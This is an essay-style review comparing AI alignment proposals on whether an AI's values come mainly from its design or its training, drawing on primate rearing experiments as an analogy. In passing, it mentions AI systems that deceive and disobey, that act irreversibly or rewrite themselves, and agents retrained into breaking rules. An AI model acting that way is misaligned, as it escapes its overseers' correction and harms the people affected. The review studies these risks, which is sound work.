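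Byrnes argues that parents can shape a child's behavior at home, but that adults often change once they live elsewhere, and that an AI that keeps learning would do the same. He therefore starts by assuming that an AI's drives and later surroundings matter more than its early training. As of January 2026, however, he calls this assumption oversimplified, because people from different cultures hold systematically different ideas of a good life and extreme neglect does great harm. An AI might also act irreversibly, or rewrite itself, before later experience could correct what it had learned early.

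Studies of monkeys and apes provide some support for both parts of this view. The behavior of adult chimpanzees in English zoos depended more on the size of their current group than on whether they had been hand-reared. But rhesus monkeys raised in isolation and left untreated were still socially inept years after leaving the chamber, and a new environment can do little for an animal that is too frightened to take part in it.

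### Can a text predictor have a childhood?

Viteri, in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, defends the opposite view, that a capable AI's training data and training procedure matter more than its underlying design. He argues that minds that work well tend to resemble one another, because different neural networks often learn the same concepts. Values are built from concepts, so he expects them to converge too. He argues that even octopuses that invented modern AI would have fairly human values, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale. Viteri is not entirely reassured, because he expects an AI to become powerful before it becomes wise, and he thinks researchers should act as good parents in the meantime.

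Byrnes objected that an AI can't have a human-like childhood unless it is already like a human child. Children play together because they have a drive to play, so a programmer who wanted an AI to do the same would have to give it a similar drive. A chess program raised in a loving home would still spend its childhood playing chess against itself.

He also described what would happen if people tried to raise a system that only predicts what comes next. When its mother began "How are", it would complete her sentence instead of answering her. It would learn to say "I'm hungry" when other people were likely to say it, not when it needed anything itself. If engineers gave it an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it would not help predict other people's words.

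Viteri replied that developers could organize training differently. A model could receive an observation, write a summary of its situation, choose an action and then learn from what happened next. Such a system would do more than continue text written by other people. But it would also need some reason to choose one action over another, and by adding one, its designers would decide part of its nature. Viteri accepts that a programmer must shape how the system interacts with its environment, but thinks a little shaping is enough. Experiments on AI systems would be needed to find out how little.

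His argument from cooperation has a gap that he partly acknowledges. A group could cooperate very well to pursue a goal people would hate, such as filling the world with paperclips. Its members can be skilled at cooperating without being concerned for others, and a monkey's social skill is likewise not evidence of its values.

### Proposals to build in values from the start

Aydin and colleagues want developers to "raise" models instead of training them. They would rewrite the training text as the experiences of a single "I". Before the text of *Moby Dick*, for example, the model would read that "I" am sitting down with the book today. Facts would come with a setting and a moral outlook, as when a kind grandfather explains forestry and also teaches care for the land. The material would progress from simple definitions of honesty to difficult dilemmas in medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues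 expect the model's skills and values to become so entangled that it would be hard to remove the values and keep the skills.

Existing models would do the rewriting, since there is too much text for people to revise. The student model would then learn its values from a teacher whose values Aydin and colleagues consider superficial. They reply that the teacher behaves well as long as nobody tries to manipulate it. That may be enough to produce well-behaved text, but the student would also learn any bias the teacher shows in ordinary conditions, and that bias would be more deeply embedded in the student than in the teacher.

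They suggest the idea but do not test it, and their comparison with childhood does not establish that it would work. A child who hears a grandfather's lesson already wants his approval and may feel bad about disappointing him, whereas a model trained on the same scene learns to predict its words. An experiment would need to test whether this training also gives the model a lasting preference.

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) proposes giving AI systems built-in traits that make them easier to teach, then adding values at each stage as their abilities grow. He suggests that a child who learns not to throw tantrums is more likely to become a responsible adult. He thinks nobody can make a generally intelligent AI conform perfectly to human wishes, because the independence and creativity that make it useful also allow it to deceive and disobey. He argues that developers should instead aim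 for behavior that is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as people expect of decent adults and trained animals.

Minai compares developers' present method of training a powerful model first and correcting it later to civilizing an adult raised by wolves. The monkey experiments give this comparison only mixed support. Isolation did far more harm in the first six months of life than in the next six, which fits his emphasis on an early start. But therapist monkeys later restored much of the isolates' social behavior, so later treatment could still help after a bad start. Minai also accepts that even deeply embedded values can fail under stress or bad influence.

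Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, trace the idea of raising a machine to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. They propose adding explicit rules to Aydin and colleagues' method. Their program lists the ethical rules that each possible action would break, then compares the actions starting with the most important rule. Protecting life has priority 100 and truthfulness 50, so the program would lie to an attacker who asks where someone is. A separate list is easier to inspect than values spread throughout a neural network. But the program depends on something else to judge correctly whether an action endangers life or manipulates a person, and a system that obeys such a list may not have acquired the values behind it.

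The main positions do not depend on the primate experiments. None of the nine references in Aydin and colleagues or the 94 in Minai concerns how monkeys or apes grow up. Yudkowsky argues from evolutionary psychology. Byrnes mentions chimpanzees in human homes, feral children and a Romanian orphanage, but not Harlow's monkeys. Finding fault with steps 1 to 3 therefore does not refute these writers, and the monkey results do not confirm them.

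### Socialization as a process of selection

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how an AI could acquire human priorities without anything like an infancy. In the model, many copies of an agent each choose between completing their task and following a rule of conduct. In each round, the environment rewards the same action for every copy. Copies that took the rewarded action multiply by *m*, and the others disappear.

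Suppose people reward the task in a share *p* of rounds and a share *f* of the copies chooses it. The population's average logarithmic growth rate is log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*). Growth is highest when *p*/*f* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*), so *f* = *p*. If people reward the task 80% of the time, the population grows fastest when 80% of the copies choose the task. If every copy always chooses the task, the population dies out the first time people reward good conduct instead.

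The agent does not know *p* in advance, so it keeps count of which action earns a reward in each kind of situation. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when the rewards reflect human judgments. Later training can undo it. Suppose an agent starts with a count of one for each action and then meets 100 cases in which people reward only good conduct. It then breaks the rule with probability 1/102, or about 1%. If developers move it to a test environment that rewards only completing the task, the probability after *k* more cases is (1 + *k*)/(102 + *k*), which is about 10% after ten cases and 50% after 100. Longer socialization takes proportionally longer to reverse, but violations become more common well before the agent's usual behavior changes.

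In this model, the environment is an instructive cause by design, because the agent learns to make whatever tradeoffs the environment rewards. Experience has the same weight whenever it occurs, which is not true of rhesus monkeys. The model describes how often an agent follows a rule, but not whether it cares about the people the rule protects. Brennan and colleagues tried similar training on small neural networks but do not claim that deployed language models work the same way. They also warn that a badly designed environment can socialize an agent toward bad behavior just as effectively.

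### Watching without taking part

Writers on AI disagree about whether a system can learn values by observing people or must interact with them. Aydin and colleagues hold that empathy, trust and reciprocity come from taking part in social life, which a model in ordinary pre-training only observes. Byrnes suspects that observation could provide most of the necessary learning and interaction a smaller part. He cites anthropological work suggesting that adults in most societies do little deliberate teaching.

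Byrnes also has a practical reason to hope that watching is enough. If a brain-like AI ran 1,000 times as fast as a person, it could gain about 20 years of experience in a week. But 2,000 hours of live conversation would add 12 weeks, because people can't speed up their talking, unless several copies could talk to different people at once. Videos can run at any speed. Developers could also label which people in the videos the AI should admire, since people tend to adopt the values of those they admire.

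Partial isolates watched and listened to other monkeys every day but still became disturbed and socially inept, which seems at first to show that normal social development requires taking part. They are a closer match for Byrnes's proposal than for an ordinary language model, because they had the innate drives of a social animal and learned about others mainly by watching.

But Byrnes does not propose removing all interaction, and a little daily play with age-mates helped surrogate-reared monkeys a great deal. Watching other mothers also seemed to help some females accept their own firstborn, though these females had a more normal early life than isolates. Together, these results suggest that a young monkey can learn from watching if it also gets some physical contact.

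The need for contact is also the main reason partial isolates reveal little about a model trained on human text. Much of their disturbed behavior looks like the result of an infant's unmet need to cling and move. A language model has no body to hold, doesn't need touch to develop, and has no infancy in which fear could disrupt its learning.

A language model also gets much more explanation of social behavior than a caged monkey does. The monkey sees another animal flinch but isn't told why, while text often describes what happened, how the people involved felt, why they acted and what others thought of them. Pre-training also adjusts the model to predict all of this, whereas a monkey may be too frightened or bored to pay attention. A model can therefore learn how people treat one another more easily than a monkey in partial isolation can learn how monkeys do.

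They do not make the model more likely to care. The monkey already has drives that make other animals' behavior matter to it, while a newly created model has only what its training produces. The analogy therefore fails, and an isolate's poor social behavior is not evidence that a model cannot acquire human-like values from text. A model's fluent description of kindness is also not evidence that it has acquired them.

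Step 5 does not follow, even if steps 1 to 4 are true. Evidence that a social animal needs company to develop normally does not rule out that a system with a different design could develop similar values in another way, but it gives no reason to think so either.

Developers could test this directly with a version of cross-fostering, training two model designs on each of two collections of text, one of which presents consistent values from the beginning, and then giving all four resulting models the same post-training. The results would support Viteri and Aydin and colleagues if the models' later choices depended mainly on the text, and Yudkowsky and Byrnes if they depended mainly on the design. The tests would have to include unfamiliar situations in which acting on a value meant giving something up, because a model can answer questions about values correctly without acting on those values.
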